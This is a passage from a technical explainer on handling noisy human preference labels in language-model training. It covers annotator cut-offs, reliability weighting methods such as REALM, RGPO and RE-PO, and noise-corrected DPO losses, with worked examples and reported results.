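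*PADMÉ* (2026) uses annotators' stated confidence to check for this problem. Its pairs are labelled by machine, and model-based filters reject the doubtful ones. Three people judged a sample of the pairs and rated each judgment as a guess (0), leaning (1) or certain (2). Filtering raised the share of labels that matched the human majority from 73.3% to 84.6%. Average confidence rose by only 0.02, which suggests that the filters had not simply removed everything difficult. But people found the remaining pairs easier to agree on, with Krippendorff's alpha rising from 0.468 to 0.694 over the same stages, so confidence alone may be a poor measure of difficulty.

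The researchers also had people judge pairs that the first filter rejected, and the label was right for 14 of 36. A developer should do the same with any cut-off, because the rejected labels are the only direct evidence of how many correct labels it discards.

Collecting more labels can make some disputed items usable. *PrivacyAlign* collects at least two annotations for each training item and adds more when there is no clear majority. This settles disagreements caused by occasional mistakes, but not those where people are evenly split on the question.

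### Losing minority views

Some of the disagreements a cut-off removes are differences of opinion. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) studies HateXplain, in which annotators labelled posts and highlighted the words that led to their choice. On posts where annotators disagreed about whether the text was hateful or merely offensive, 58.2% of the pairs with different labels had both highlighted more than half of the words that either person highlighted. Some pairs had highlighted exactly the same words. This is fairly good evidence that both people had read the post and disagreed about when offensive text becomes hateful, although a careless reader can also highlight an obvious slur.

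*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), citing Zhang and colleagues, attributes fewer than a quarter of the disagreements in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 to pure annotation error. Even if the true share were twice as high, an agreement cut-off would remove as many differences of opinion as mistakes.

Cut-offs on annotators' scores can be just as indiscriminate. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested them on two datasets whose creators had already identified spammers using several sources of evidence, such as attention checks. One has safety ratings from 123 people, 19 of them spammers, and the other is a survey of 207 Mechanical Turk workers, 40 of them spammers. The researchers scored everyone by three common methods that use only the labels, then removed people in order, starting with the lowest score.

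In the survey, no cut-off under any method removed more spammers than genuine respondents. In the safety ratings, two of the methods did better than removing nobody, but only when they removed less than 10% of annotators, and they did best at 2–4%. Removing more than about 5% of annotators generally moved the average ratings away from those of the genuine annotators. Fleisig and colleagues therefore recommend removing fewer than 5% when a dataset should represent a range of opinions, although this leaves most of the spammers in the dataset.

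The scoring methods failed partly because they are based on the assumption that spammers answer at random. Most of the spammers looked much like everyone else, and those who stood out tended to give the same answer nearly every time. Someone who marks everything "safe" will agree with the majority on 85% of items if 85% of items are safe, and a careful annotator with stricter views could easily score lower. The virtual try-on project's limit on identical answers directly targets spammers who repeat one answer. Completion times and gold questions are also useful because they don't depend on whether an annotator shares the majority's opinions.

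A uniform cut-off can also affect one part of a dataset more than the rest. In HelpSteer3-Preference, ratings for multilingual prompts cluster around zero, while those for general, science and coding prompts cluster around clear preferences for one side. Leaving out pairs that round to zero therefore removes a larger share of the multilingual training data. Wang and colleagues suggest that the difference may be partly due to the use of another contractor, whose annotators gave more cautious ratings. If so, the cut-off would remove pairs because of how annotators used the scale. A quality filter may also have changed whose standards count in PluriHarms, where removing inconsistent annotators flipped 18.6% of majority harm labels.

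### Choosing and checking a threshold

The safest way to choose a cut-off is to treat it like any other training setting and test it on data not used for filtering. The following procedure works for all four kinds of cut-off.

1. Before scoring anyone, set aside a random sample of prompts with all their responses and labels. Have trusted annotators relabel the pairs, preferably several people per pair, and record where they disagree. Split the sample into a validation set for choosing the cut-off and a test set for the final check. Neither set should go through the filter, because a filtered test favours the model trained on filtered data.

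2. Pick three or four candidate cut-offs in advance, including no cut-off at all. Use adjusted scores for annotators with few labels. The signal formula can rule out candidates that discard a lot of data from people well above the break-even accuracy.

3. For each candidate, also make a dataset of the same size by removing labels at random. If the filtered data does no better than this, the cut-off isn't finding bad labels.

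4. Train a small reward model on each dataset, several times with different random seeds, and measure its accuracy on the validation set. About 1,000 pairs are enough to detect a difference of 2 percentage points between two reward models that disagree on 10% of pairs. Smaller differences need more pairs.

5. Break the results down by subject, language and difficulty, and by annotator group if the project has that information. Compare how much data each part has lost. An overall gain can hide a loss on hard questions or in one language.

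6. Ask trusted annotators to judge 100 or so of the excluded labels without telling them what the filter decided. In the example with 10,000 labels, if more than about 66% of the excluded labels turned out to be right, the cut-off would be removing too much. For a filter on items, the reviewers should also note which excluded pairs have no clear answer, since those need a decision about whose preferences the model should follow.

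7. Choose the mildest cut-off whose validation result is within the margin of error of the best. This keeps more data and leaves less room for luck.

8. Train the full model with that cut-off and without it, and compare the two once on the test set. People should judge at least some of the answers, and any model used as a judge should be different from the one that filtered the labels. If the gain disappears, the developer should keep the unfiltered data, because trying more cut-offs until one passes would turn the test set into another validation set.

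## Weighting labels by credibility instead of discarding them

A cut-off treats an annotator just below it as worthless and one just above it as fully trustworthy. A weight can instead count someone who is right 60% of the time as slightly informative. For close pairs with random errors, the ideal weight is proportional to $2q-1$, which is 0 for an annotator who guesses and 1 for one who is always right. With these weights, the useful signal from each group simply adds up:

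$$\sum_j n_j\,(2q_j-1)^2$$

where $n_j$ is the number of labels from group $j$. The table applies this to the earlier example of 10,000 labels, 7,000 of them from annotators who are 85% accurate.

| Accuracy of the other 3,000 labels | Signal, all labels equal | Signal, weaker group dropped | Signal, labels weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 2,704 | 3,430 | 3,460 |
| 0.66 | 3,434 | 3,430 | 3,737 |
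| 0.70 | 3,721 | 3,430 | 3,910 |

Weighting gives the strongest signal in every row, though it adds only 1% when the weaker annotators are barely better than chance. The weights also don't have to be exact. If the developer thinks the 70% group is only 60% accurate and gives it half the correct weight, the signal is still 3,794.

But somebody has to estimate the accuracies, and three recent methods do this in different ways.

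### REALM: classification labels

Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, present a method for SFT on tasks with a fixed list of possible labels. Each annotator $i$ has an expertise value $\beta_i$ between 0 and 1, which has nothing to do with the $\beta$ in DPO. The method treats a recorded label as a mixture of the model's own prediction and a random guess:

$$P(\text{label } y \mid x, i) = \beta_i\,P_\theta(y \mid x) + \frac{1-\beta_i}{K}$$

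Here $P_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability the model gives to label $y$ for text $x$, and $K$ is the number of possible labels. Training minimises the negative logarithm of this mixture, adjusting the model and the $\beta$ values together. If every $\beta$ is 1, the method is ordinary SFT. Otherwise, it multiplies each label's usual gradient by

$$\frac{\beta_i P_\theta}{\beta_i P_\theta + (1-\beta_i)/K}$$

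Suppose there are two possible labels and the model assigns each a probability of 50%. A label from an annotator with a $\beta$ of 0.9 then has a weight of 0.9, and one from an annotator with a $\beta$ of 0.1 has a weight of 0.1. The weight also depends on the probability the model assigns to the recorded label. If that probability is only 5%, the two weights fall to 0.47 and 0.01.

An annotator's $\beta$ rises when the model gives their labels a probability above $1/K$ and falls when the probability is lower. This works even with one label per item, where Dawid–Skene can't estimate annotators' error rates, because it compares each label with the model's prediction rather than with another annotator's label. The model can learn to predict careful labels because, unlike most careless ones, they follow patterns that carry over from one text to the next.

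Ghiasvand and colleagues tested REALM on real crowd labels for personal attacks, toxicity, film reviews and emotions. The table gives the test accuracy of a 250-million-parameter model.

| Dataset | One label per item: ordinary SFT / REALM | All labels: ordinary SFT / majority vote / Dawid–Skene / REALM |
|---|---|---|
| WikiAttack | 84.7% / 92.4% | 84.6 / 84.9 / 91.6 / 93.5% |
| WikiToxicity | 63.7% / 67.8% | 70.8 / 66.6 / 69.9 / 73.1% |
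| SentPolarity | 84.2% / 87.0% | 88.2 / 86.7 / 88.6 / 89.3% |
| GoEmotions | 62.1% / 62.5% | 61.3 / 61.6 / 60.6 / 61.5% |

On WikiAttack, REALM recovered about two-thirds of the gap between ordinary SFT and the 96.3% that the model reached with correct labels. GoEmotions served as a control because trained raters of similar quality labelled it. REALM made almost no difference there, as expected for a dataset without bad annotators.

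The other three datasets were unusually favourable to weighting. For WikiAttack, the researchers kept only the 150 workers whose labels matched the correct answers most often and the 150 whose labels matched least often. With a pool this polarised, a simple cut-off might have achieved much of the gain, but they didn't test one. Dawid–Skene also came within 2 points of REALM on WikiAttack when all the labels were available.

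### What REALM learns about annotators

The paper describes $\beta$ as the probability that an annotator's label is correct, but this doesn't quite match the formula. Guesses are sometimes right, so an annotator's accuracy should be $q = \beta + (1-\beta)/K$. The difference matters when judging how well REALM recovers expertise. In one simulation, three annotators were 90%, 50% and 10% accurate on multiple-choice questions. The table compares the $\beta$ implied by the formula with the $\beta$ REALM learned.

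| Dataset | Options | Passes through the training data | 90% accurate: implied / learned $\beta$ | 50% accurate: implied / learned $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 2 | 0.8 | 0.80 / 0.30 | 0 / 0.01 |
| OpenBookQA | 4 | 2.9 | 0.87 / 0.82 | 0.33 / 0.33 |
| RiddleSense | 5 | 3.6 | 0.88 / 0.89 | 0.38 / 0.39 |
| ARC | 4 | 9.5 | 0.87 / 0.95 | 0.33 / 0.71 |
| PubMedQA | 3 | 28 | 0.85 / 0.99 | 0.25 / 0.82 |

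The estimates for OpenBookQA and RiddleSense are very good, though reading $\beta$ as accuracy makes them look worse. On ARC and PubMedQA, the middling annotator's $\beta$ is far too high. Training made the most passes through the data on these two datasets, so memorisation is a likely reason. A model that has memorised an annotator's wrong labels predicts them confidently, which raises that annotator's $\beta$.

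REALM had the opposite problem on PIQA, where it ranked its annotators correctly but gave the good one a $\beta$ of only 0.30. Ghiasvand and colleagues attribute this to PIQA's two-option format, which makes the random-guess part of the mixture hard to tell apart from the model's prediction. Accuracy also depended heavily on how fast the $\beta$ values could change. It was 65.7% with a fast setting and 40.9% with a slow one, because the model had already learned the bad labels by the time the slow $\beta$ values moved. These results are worrying for preference data, where every label is a choice between two options.

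Across the simulations, REALM beat ordinary SFT in 152 of 162 settings, by 5 points on average. The largest gain, from 26% to 76% on PIQA, came with two annotators who were right only 10% of the time, and few real projects have labels that bad. The researchers call these annotators near-random, but random guesses between two options would be right half the time. Because these annotators were usually wrong, most of the training labels were reversed, and ordinary SFT learned the reversed answers.

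Seven of the ten losses came from PubMedQA, in tests where each annotator made the same kind of mistake every time. Ghiasvand and colleagues blame the small training set of 450 questions. Another possible cause is the published formula for these mistakes, which moves the answer a fixed number of places along the list of options. With three options, it moves one annotator's answer back to the correct label. If the researchers implemented the formula as written, that annotator never made a mistake, and REALM had little noise to remove.

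REALM doesn't apply to written demonstrations, because free text has no list of $K$ answers to guess from. The experiments used Flan-T5 models of at most 780 million parameters, which are small by current standards. Larger models gained more from REALM in the simulations, but on WikiAttack with one label per item, the gain shrank from 7.7 points for the 250-million-parameter model to 3.5 points for the 780-million-parameter model.

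### RGPO: preference pairs with several labels

Huang and colleagues presented Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO) at the ICML conference in 2026. It scores annotators before training starts, using the Dawid–Skene procedure and the score $q_j$ described earlier. The remaining steps are:

1. Take the most probable true label for each pair (A, B or tie) and drop the pair if that label is a tie. Otherwise, the more probable winner becomes the chosen response.
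2. Among the annotators who picked a side, work out what share of the total reliability favours A:

$$P_A = \frac{\sum_{j\text{ chose A}} q_j}{\sum_{j\text{ chose A or B}} q_j}, \qquad P_B = 1-P_A$$

3. Measure how strongly these annotators agree. The entropy $H$ is 0 if they all chose the same response and 1 if they are evenly split:

$$s = 1 - H, \qquad H = -P_A\log_2 P_A - P_B\log_2 P_B$$

4. Convert the agreement into a weight, with $\lambda$ normally set to 1:

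$$\tilde s = \tfrac12\left(1+\tanh\frac{s}{\lambda}\right)$$

5. Multiply each pair's DPO loss by its weight:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RGPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{D}\left[\tilde s\,\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\rho_\theta(y_w)}{\rho_\theta(y_l)}\right)\right]$$

Anyone implementing the method from the paper should check the signs, because +1 means response B in one part and response A in another.

The weights vary only modestly. With four equally reliable annotators, a unanimous pair has a weight of 0.88, a 3–1 pair 0.59 and a 2–2 pair 0.50, so an evenly split pair that passes the first step still counts more than half as much as a unanimous one. Annotators' individual scores matter even less. If the lone dissenter in a 3–1 split scores 0.8 and the other three score 0.5, the weight falls only from 0.59 to 0.53.

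Huang and colleagues trained Llama and Qwen models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on MultiPref and on the individual annotations from HelpSteer2. They tested the models on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, two benchmarks in which a language model compares each answer with one from an older GPT-4 model. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts and adjusts its win rate for answer length, while Arena-Hard has 500 difficult prompts.

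| Model and training data | AlpacaEval 2: untrained / DPO / RGPO | Arena-Hard: untrained / DPO / RGPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, MultiPref | 30.3 / 35.6 / 38.3% | 36.9 / 43.7 / 46.6% |
| Qwen, MultiPref | 49.1 / 50.8 / 52.0% | 74.4 / 78.2 / 77.1% |
| Llama, HelpSteer2 | 30.3 / 28.8 / 31.8% | 36.9 / 35.0 / 36.7% |
| Qwen, HelpSteer2 | 49.1 / 44.3 / 46.4% | 74.4 / 74.8 / 76.9% |

"Untrained" means the original chat model, before training on these preferences. RGPO beat plain DPO in seven of the eight comparisons, usually by 1 to 3 points. On HelpSteer2, much of that gain came from reducing the harm done by DPO, which lowered the AlpacaEval score of both models. Even with RGPO, Qwen scored below its starting point. RGPO also reduced the harm done by SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference model. Training on HelpSteer2 with SimPO cut Llama's Arena-Hard score from 36.9% to 6.1%. With RGPO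 the score was 26.1%, still below that of the untrained model.

HelpSteer2 does not include annotator identities, so Huang and colleagues used each rating's position in the list as a stand-in. The positions scored from 0.48 to 0.70, and they take these differences as evidence that the stand-ins capture something real about annotators' behaviour. But the fourth and fifth ratings come mostly from disputed items, so lower or unusual scores in those positions could reflect harder items rather than worse annotators.

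### How much of the gain is filtering

RGPO is meant to weight labels instead of discarding them, but it also discards many pairs as ties. When annotators count equally, 12.3% of MultiPref pairs are ties. RGPO's estimates raise this share to 29.0%, which cuts the number of training pairs from 9,177 to 7,424. On HelpSteer2, the share rises from 11.7% to 31.9%.

The ablation on MultiPref removed either the reliability estimates, which choose the labels and find the ties, or the pair weights. Huang and colleagues also tried dropping the labels that annotators had marked as not confident or a random guess, keeping those marked absolutely confident or fairly confident.

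| Training method, Llama on MultiPref | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| DPO after removing unconfident labels | 36.1% | 45.2% |
| RGPO without reliability estimates | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| RGPO without pair weights | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| Full RGPO | 38.3% | 46.6% |

Without the weights, RGPO kept 70% of its gain on AlpacaEval and 59% on Arena-Hard. Using the weights without the reliability estimates produced almost no gain. So most of the benefit came from choosing different winners and dropping more pairs, but the ablation doesn't show how much each contributed. Training DPO with the ordinary majority labels on the same 7,424 pairs would show this and take little compute.

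The tests of $\lambda$ also cast doubt on the benefit of the weights. Raising $\lambda$ to 3 puts all the weights between 0.50 and 0.66, so pairs count nearly equally, yet this setting gave the best AlpacaEval score, 39.1%. A $\lambda$ of 2.5 produces nearly identical weights but scored 36.4%, a difference that looks like random variation between training runs. The paper lists only one random seed, so the 1-point differences in the ablation may also be due to chance.

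Huang and colleagues also report that RGPO speeds up training, which they credit to cleaner data and adaptive weights. But the time per pass and the number of pairs both fell by 19%, so any filter that removed as many pairs would have saved as much time.

Filtering by stated confidence is crude, but it worked surprisingly well. It removed only 1,712 of 41,844 annotations (4%), yet achieved about half of RGPO's gain on Arena-Hard. It did little for the length-adjusted AlpacaEval score and slightly lowered the unadjusted one. RGPO scored higher but also removed far more data, so the result doesn't show that estimated reliability is better than stated confidence at picking which labels to remove. A confidence filter could hardly have removed much more from this dataset, because annotators called themselves absolutely confident in 69% of their judgements, despite agreeing with each other rather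 poorly.

### RE-PO: updating credibility during training

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Optimization*, estimate credibility while the language model trains. They later published the method at the ICLR conference as *RE-PO* (2026). Every annotator starts with the same reliability, normally 0.9, and each batch of training pairs goes through these steps:

1. Calculate the probability $p$, according to the current model, that the recorded winner is the better response. For DPO, this is the Bradley–Terry probability from the model's implied rewards.
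2. Combine $p$ with the annotator's reliability $q_k$ to get the credibility of the label:

$$w = \frac{p\,q_k}{p\,q_k + (1-p)(1-q_k)}$$

3. Train the model on both possible answers, in proportion to their credibility, by minimising $-w\log p-(1-w)\log(1-p)$.
4. Move each annotator's reliability towards the average credibility $\bar w$ of their labels in the batch, with $\alpha$ normally set to 0.1:

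$$q_k \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,q_k + \alpha\,\bar w$$

RE-PO is closely related to REALM. With two options and $\beta = 2q-1$, REALM's mixture becomes $pq+(1-p)(1-q)$, which is the probability that RE-PO assigns to a recorded label. Both methods use the earlier formula for random flips, with a separate flip rate for each annotator.

The loss in step 3 pushes the implied reward gap towards the recorded winner by $w-p$, whereas ordinary DPO pushes it by $1-p$. The table uses $q_k = 0.9$.

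| Model's probability that the label is right | Label credibility $w$ | Push under RE-PO | Push under DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.98 |

RE-PO largely ignores the most surprising labels, which have the greatest effect under DPO. As long as an annotator's reliability $q_k$ is above 0.5, $w$ is always greater than $p$, so even the least credible label still moves the model weakly towards the recorded winner. Cao and colleagues write that a very doubtful label reverses the direction of training, but under the formulas this happens only when $q_k$ is below 0.5.

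Some of the labels that RE-PO gave low credibility look wrong. In one pair, the prompt asked for a single number from 1 to 14 to classify a text about a film. Both responses gave the right number, but the response labeled as preferred then rambled through a series of invented problems, some with wrong answers, while the rejected one added a brief explanation. RE-PO gave that label a credibility of 0.04.

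The main experiments added RE-PO to DPO and three similar methods. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Training method and data | Mistral 7B: standard / with RE-PO | Llama 3 8B: standard / with RE-PO |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, UltraFeedback | 28.5 / 35.5% | 40.8 / 44.1% |
| IPO, UltraFeedback | 30.8 / 32.9% | 43.6 / 48.3% |
| SimPO, UltraFeedback | 28.3 / 30.4% | 44.5 / 46.9% |
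| CPO, UltraFeedback | 26.3 / 27.6% | 35.9 / 40.1% |
| DPO, MultiPref | 28.8 / 31.8% | 36.7 / 41.1% |

RE-PO improved all ten results, but only the two on MultiPref test annotator credibility. Those gains were 3.0 and 4.4 points, and they were similar when a different language model was the judge. The other eight results used UltraFeedback, which doesn't identify annotators, so the researchers treated all its labels as coming from one person. These eight show that giving less weight to labels the model rates as unlikely to be correct can help. In two of them, though, label smoothing, which assumes the same small error rate for every label, worked better than RE-PO.

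The 7-point gain for Mistral also depends on well-chosen settings. Cao and colleagues tested seven other combinations of the starting reliability and $\alpha$ on the same benchmark. All seven beat plain DPO, but the average gain was 2.8 points, which is probably a better estimate of what a developer would get on the first attempt.

### The 227 MultiPref annotators

After training on MultiPref, RE-PO gave most of the 227 annotators reliability scores close to 1, with a tail of scores well below that. The tail remained when the researchers changed the starting reliability or the base model, so the initial guess alone doesn't explain it. But both choices affected the scores. Raising the starting reliability from 0.80 to 0.99 moved the main group closer to 1, and scores were generally less spread out with Llama than with Mistral.

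RGPO gave the same dataset's annotators an average score of 0.646, but its scores and RE-PO's measure different things. RGPO counts a missed tie as an error, while RE-PO can attribute a disagreement to the two responses being nearly equal, without lowering either annotator's score. The scores are useful for ranking annotators within one method, but neither is good evidence that an annotator is 65% or 95% accurate.

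RGPO and RE-PO also treat new annotators differently. In RGPO, a few unlucky labels can give a new annotator a very low score. In RE-PO, $\alpha$ limits how far each batch can move the score, so new annotators keep most of their starting reliability at first. After ten batches containing their labels, 35% of the score still comes from the starting value. This protects people who label only occasionally, including spammers.

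Cao and colleagues prove that the estimated reliabilities converge to the true values if the model's probabilities are already correct. They also ran a test with a 500-million-parameter model, using GPT-4o's judgements as the truth. As they added noise to one annotator's labels, the estimates closely followed that annotator's true reliability. The noise was artificial, though, and a test with annotators who share the model's prejudices would have been much harder.

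### Choosing between the methods

| | REALM | RGPO | RE-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of feedback | Classification labels | Preference pairs | Preference pairs |
| Labels needed per item | One | Several | One |
| Annotator identities | Required | Required, or a stand-in | Required to score people, but not to score labels |
| Extra computing | One extra number per annotator | A quick calculation before training | 11% more training time on average, 32–40% with SimPO |
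| What makes a label credible | The model being trained finds it plausible | Reliable annotators agree on it | The model being trained finds it plausible |

For preference data with one label per pair, RE-PO is the only option of the three. With several labels per pair, nobody has fairly compared it with RGPO. On MultiPref with Llama, RE-PO gained 4.4 points on AlpacaEval and RGPO gained 2.8, but the training settings were different and the DPO baselines differed by about a point.

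REALM and RE-PO both assume that an annotator is equally likely to err on an easy item and a hard one. That fits someone who sometimes clicks without reading. It fits less well for someone who reads carefully but misses fine distinctions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics of the subject, describes an alternative that gives each annotator a rationality parameter $k_j$:

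$$P(j \text{ prefers A}) = \sigma\big(k_j\,(r_A-r_B)\big)$$

An annotator with a $k_j$ of 0.5 picks the better response 88% of the time when the reward gap is 4, but only 56% of the time when the gap is 0.5. Their labels on obvious pairs deserve almost full trust, and giving all their labels the same weight would undervalue those labels.

Weighting can also sharply reduce the influence of minority views, because models like Dawid–Skene treat disagreement as unreliability, as the survey *Beyond Consensus* (2026) points out. In the earlier example, the fifth of annotators who preferred follow-up questions got a credibility of 0.6 and everyone else got 1. With weights proportional to $2q-1$, the minority's share of the vote on the disputed pairs falls from 20% to under 5%, which is only slightly better than the zero they would get from a cut-off.

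### When the model's own bias decides who is credible

In a simulation with one 90% accurate annotator and two 10% accurate ones, Dawid–Skene favoured the two inaccurate annotators, and the resulting model scored 19% on OpenBookQA, compared with 57% for REALM. REALM probably did better because the language model could already answer many of the questions correctly, which let it identify the accurate annotator. But this method will just as readily favour annotators who share the model's errors.

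Suppose a model gives the longer response in every pair an 80% chance of being better, when the longer response is actually better in 60% of pairs. Xavier reads carefully and picks the better response 90% of the time. Yolanda always picks the longer one, so she is right 60% of the time. If RE-PO's scores settle while the model still has this bias, Yolanda ends up with a reliability of 1 and Xavier with 0.63.

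On pairs where the shorter response is better, ordinary DPO would correct much of the bias if the two annotators supplied equal numbers of labels, since the model gives Xavier's labels low probability and they therefore have a large effect. Under RE-PO with the settled scores, the same set of labels pushes the model further towards the longer response, because the bias itself determined which annotator's labels count more.

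This outcome depends on whether the model unlearns its bias before the reliability scores settle, since RE-PO would still push it towards the shorter response while both annotators are at the starting reliability of 0.9. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could give high confidence to wrong labels. They didn't see this in their experiments, but they started from capable chat models and judged success with other language models, which may share the trained models' preferences.

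The same work by an annotator could be rated reliable using one base model and careless using another, because reward models can inherit different values from their base models. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compares reward models built on Llama and Gemma and finds systematic differences in the values they reward. The differences remained when the researchers trained their own reward models and controlled for the source and amount of preference data.

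RGPO avoids this loop because it fixes the scores before the model sees any labels. But if most annotators share a bias, they will vouch for each other instead. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, prove that a method which treats such judgements as independent can become arbitrarily confident in a wrong label. Suppose five reviewers, each thought to be 80% accurate, all approve a label that began with even odds. If they are independent, the label is 99.9% likely to be right. If there is a 10% chance that a shared bias would make them all approve it whether or not it is right, the probability falls to 80%. With ten reviewers, it falls further, to 66%, because unanimity among that many fallible people suggests a shared bias.

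Yang and colleagues' method estimates label correctness and shared reviewer bias together, and can request a new label when reviewing the old one again would add no information. In simulations where shared bias made repeated reviews unreliable, it reduced the combined cost of checks and errors by an average of 4.65% compared with estimating correctness and bias separately. The developer must specify the possible biases and how they affect judgements, which is fairly easy for length bias but much harder for biases nobody has identified.

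Simple checks are more practical when a developer suspects a particular bias. The developer can score the annotators with two unrelated base models and see whether the same people score lowest. They can also compare how often high-scoring and low-scoring annotators choose the longer response. The best check is to use gold questions that an annotator with the bias would get wrong. On pairs where experts have confirmed that the shorter response is better, Xavier would get about 90% right and Yolanda would get none.

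## Correcting the training loss when annotators are not identified

Most public preference datasets have one label per pair and no record of who gave it. RE-PO can run on such data only by treating all the labels as one person's. A simpler option is to estimate a flip rate, $\varepsilon$, for the whole dataset and adjust the training loss for it.

### Two corrections that pull in opposite directions

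Eric Mitchell, one of the inventors of DPO, proposed conservative DPO in a 2023 note. It mixes the usual loss for the recorded label with the loss for the opposite label:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(\text{chosen, rejected}) + \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(\text{rejected, chosen})$$

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtract the second term instead and rescale the result:

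$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rob}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(\text{chosen, rejected}) - \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(\text{rejected, chosen})}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.2 and the model already favours the chosen response by an implied reward gap of 2. The usual loss is 0.127 for the recorded label and 2.127 for the opposite one. Conservative DPO gives $0.8 \times 0.127 + 0.2 \times 2.127 = 0.53$, and robust DPO gives $(0.8 \times 0.127 - 0.2 \times 2.127)/0.6 = -0.54$.

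The losses for the two labels differ by the gap, $z$. Conservative DPO therefore adds $\varepsilon z$ to the usual loss, which penalises large gaps, while robust DPO subtracts $\varepsilon z/(1-2\varepsilon)$, which rewards them. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes the gap towards the recorded winner when $\varepsilon$ is 0.2.

| Model's probability that the label is right | Plain DPO | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO |
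|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.02 | −0.18 | 0.35 |
| 0.88 | 0.12 | −0.08 | 0.45 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 1.21 |
| 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 1.31 |

Conservative DPO widens the gap only until the model gives the recorded label a probability of 80%, a gap of 1.39, and narrows it if the model is more confident than that. One flipped label on a rare comparison therefore can't drive the gap towards infinity. Robust DPO has no such stopping point for a single label, and its push towards the recorded label stays above 0.33 however confident the model becomes.

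The robust loss pushes harder on labels even though some may be wrong, because the extra push from correct labels cancels out, on average, the opposite push from flipped ones. In the example, the robust loss is −0.54 for a correct label and 2.79 for a flipped one. With 20% of labels flipped, the average is $0.8 \times (-0.54) + 0.2 \times 2.79 = 0.13$. The robust loss is unbiased in the sense that this average equals the plain DPO loss on the correct label.

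Conservative DPO mainly keeps a model from becoming overconfident and does not undo label flips. If 90% of people prefer A, flipping 20% of the labels shrinks the learned reward gap from 2.20 to 1.05, and conservative DPO shrinks it further, to 0.59. Robust DPO restores the gap to 2.20.

Robust DPO's correction makes training noisier. In the example, a label's two possible losses are 3.3 apart, compared with 2 for plain DPO. At a flip rate of 40%, they would be 10 apart. Chowdhury and colleagues prove, for a simplified model that trains only the weights on fixed features, that robust DPO needs about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many labels as plain DPO with clean data. The same factor applies to finding the majority on a close comparison, so the correction removes the bias without recovering the lost information. With one label per pair, the effects of flipped labels have to cancel across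 similar pairs, and they will cancel less in a large model that can memorise each pair separately.

### A wrong guess of the flip rate

The proof assumes that the developer knows $\varepsilon$. If the developer guesses $\hat\varepsilon$ and a share $\tilde p$ of the recorded labels favours A, robust DPO learns a preference of

$$\frac{\tilde p - \hat\varepsilon}{1-2\hat\varepsilon}$$

The table continues the example, with a true preference of 0.9, a true flip rate of 20% and a true gap of 2.20.

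| Guessed flip rate | Gap learned by conservative DPO | Gap learned by robust DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 1.39 |
| 20% | 0.59 | 2.20 |
| 25% | 0.49 | 3.89 |
| 30% | 0.39 | Grows without limit |

Guessing too low a noise rate leaves part of the noise uncorrected, which is no worse than using plain DPO. Guessing too high is much more dangerous because the robust loss can then have no minimum. In this example, that happens once the guess reaches 26%, the share of recorded labels that favour B. On pairs where everybody prefers the same response, it happens with any guess above the true rate.

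It therefore makes sense to use a low estimate of the noise rate. A developer could have trusted annotators relabel 400 random pairs. If they reject 20% of the original labels, the margin of error is about 4 points, so 16% would be a sensible setting.

Chowdhury and colleagues treat $\varepsilon$ as a setting to tune. On Anthropic's HH data, they tried 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, and 10% gave the best accuracy on part of the test set. That is well below the published estimates of crowd workers' error rates, which range from 19% to 37%. Robust DPO may work best when $\varepsilon$ is set below the true error rate, in which case the tuned value is a poor estimate of that rate.

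### The first results

The main experiment asked a small language model, GPT-2 large, to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, from 0 to 1. The researchers made 10,000 training pairs, dropped close comparisons and flipped 40% of the labels.

| Training method | Clean labels, usual loss | 40% flipped, usual loss | 40% flipped, conservative loss | 40% flipped, robust loss |
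|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Reward model and reinforcement learning | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

Robust DPO achieved its impressive score on a task that suits it unusually well. Every pair follows the same rule, that positive is better, so errors on different pairs cancel easily. The conservative loss hurt DPO but helped the reward model.

The researchers then trained Llama 2 7B on the original HH labels. Robust DPO improved on the SFT model's win rate by 51.2%, compared with 45.8% for plain DPO and 39.2% for conservative DPO. Both corrections assumed a label-flip rate of 10%, the value chosen for robust DPO.

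### Soft labels from reward models

A single flip rate implies that annotators mislabel obvious pairs as often as difficult ones. Soft labels avoid this by recording a probability for each pair, such as 0.8 for response A. If many people labelled the pair, the developer can use the share who chose A. If only one person did, the developer has to estimate the probability another way.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, trained ten reward models on the same HH labels in different random orders. For each pair, they subtracted the rejected response's score from the chosen response's score, averaged the difference over the ten models, and called the result the preference strength, $\hat\mu$. It was negative for about a quarter of the training pairs, meaning that the models on average scored the rejected response higher even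 after training on the opposite label.

In one such pair, a user asks how to study efficiently for a test. The chosen response is "That's a tough one", the rejected one is a paragraph of reasonable advice, and the strength is −5.86. In another, both responses ask the user what kind of running they have in mind, and the strength is almost exactly zero.

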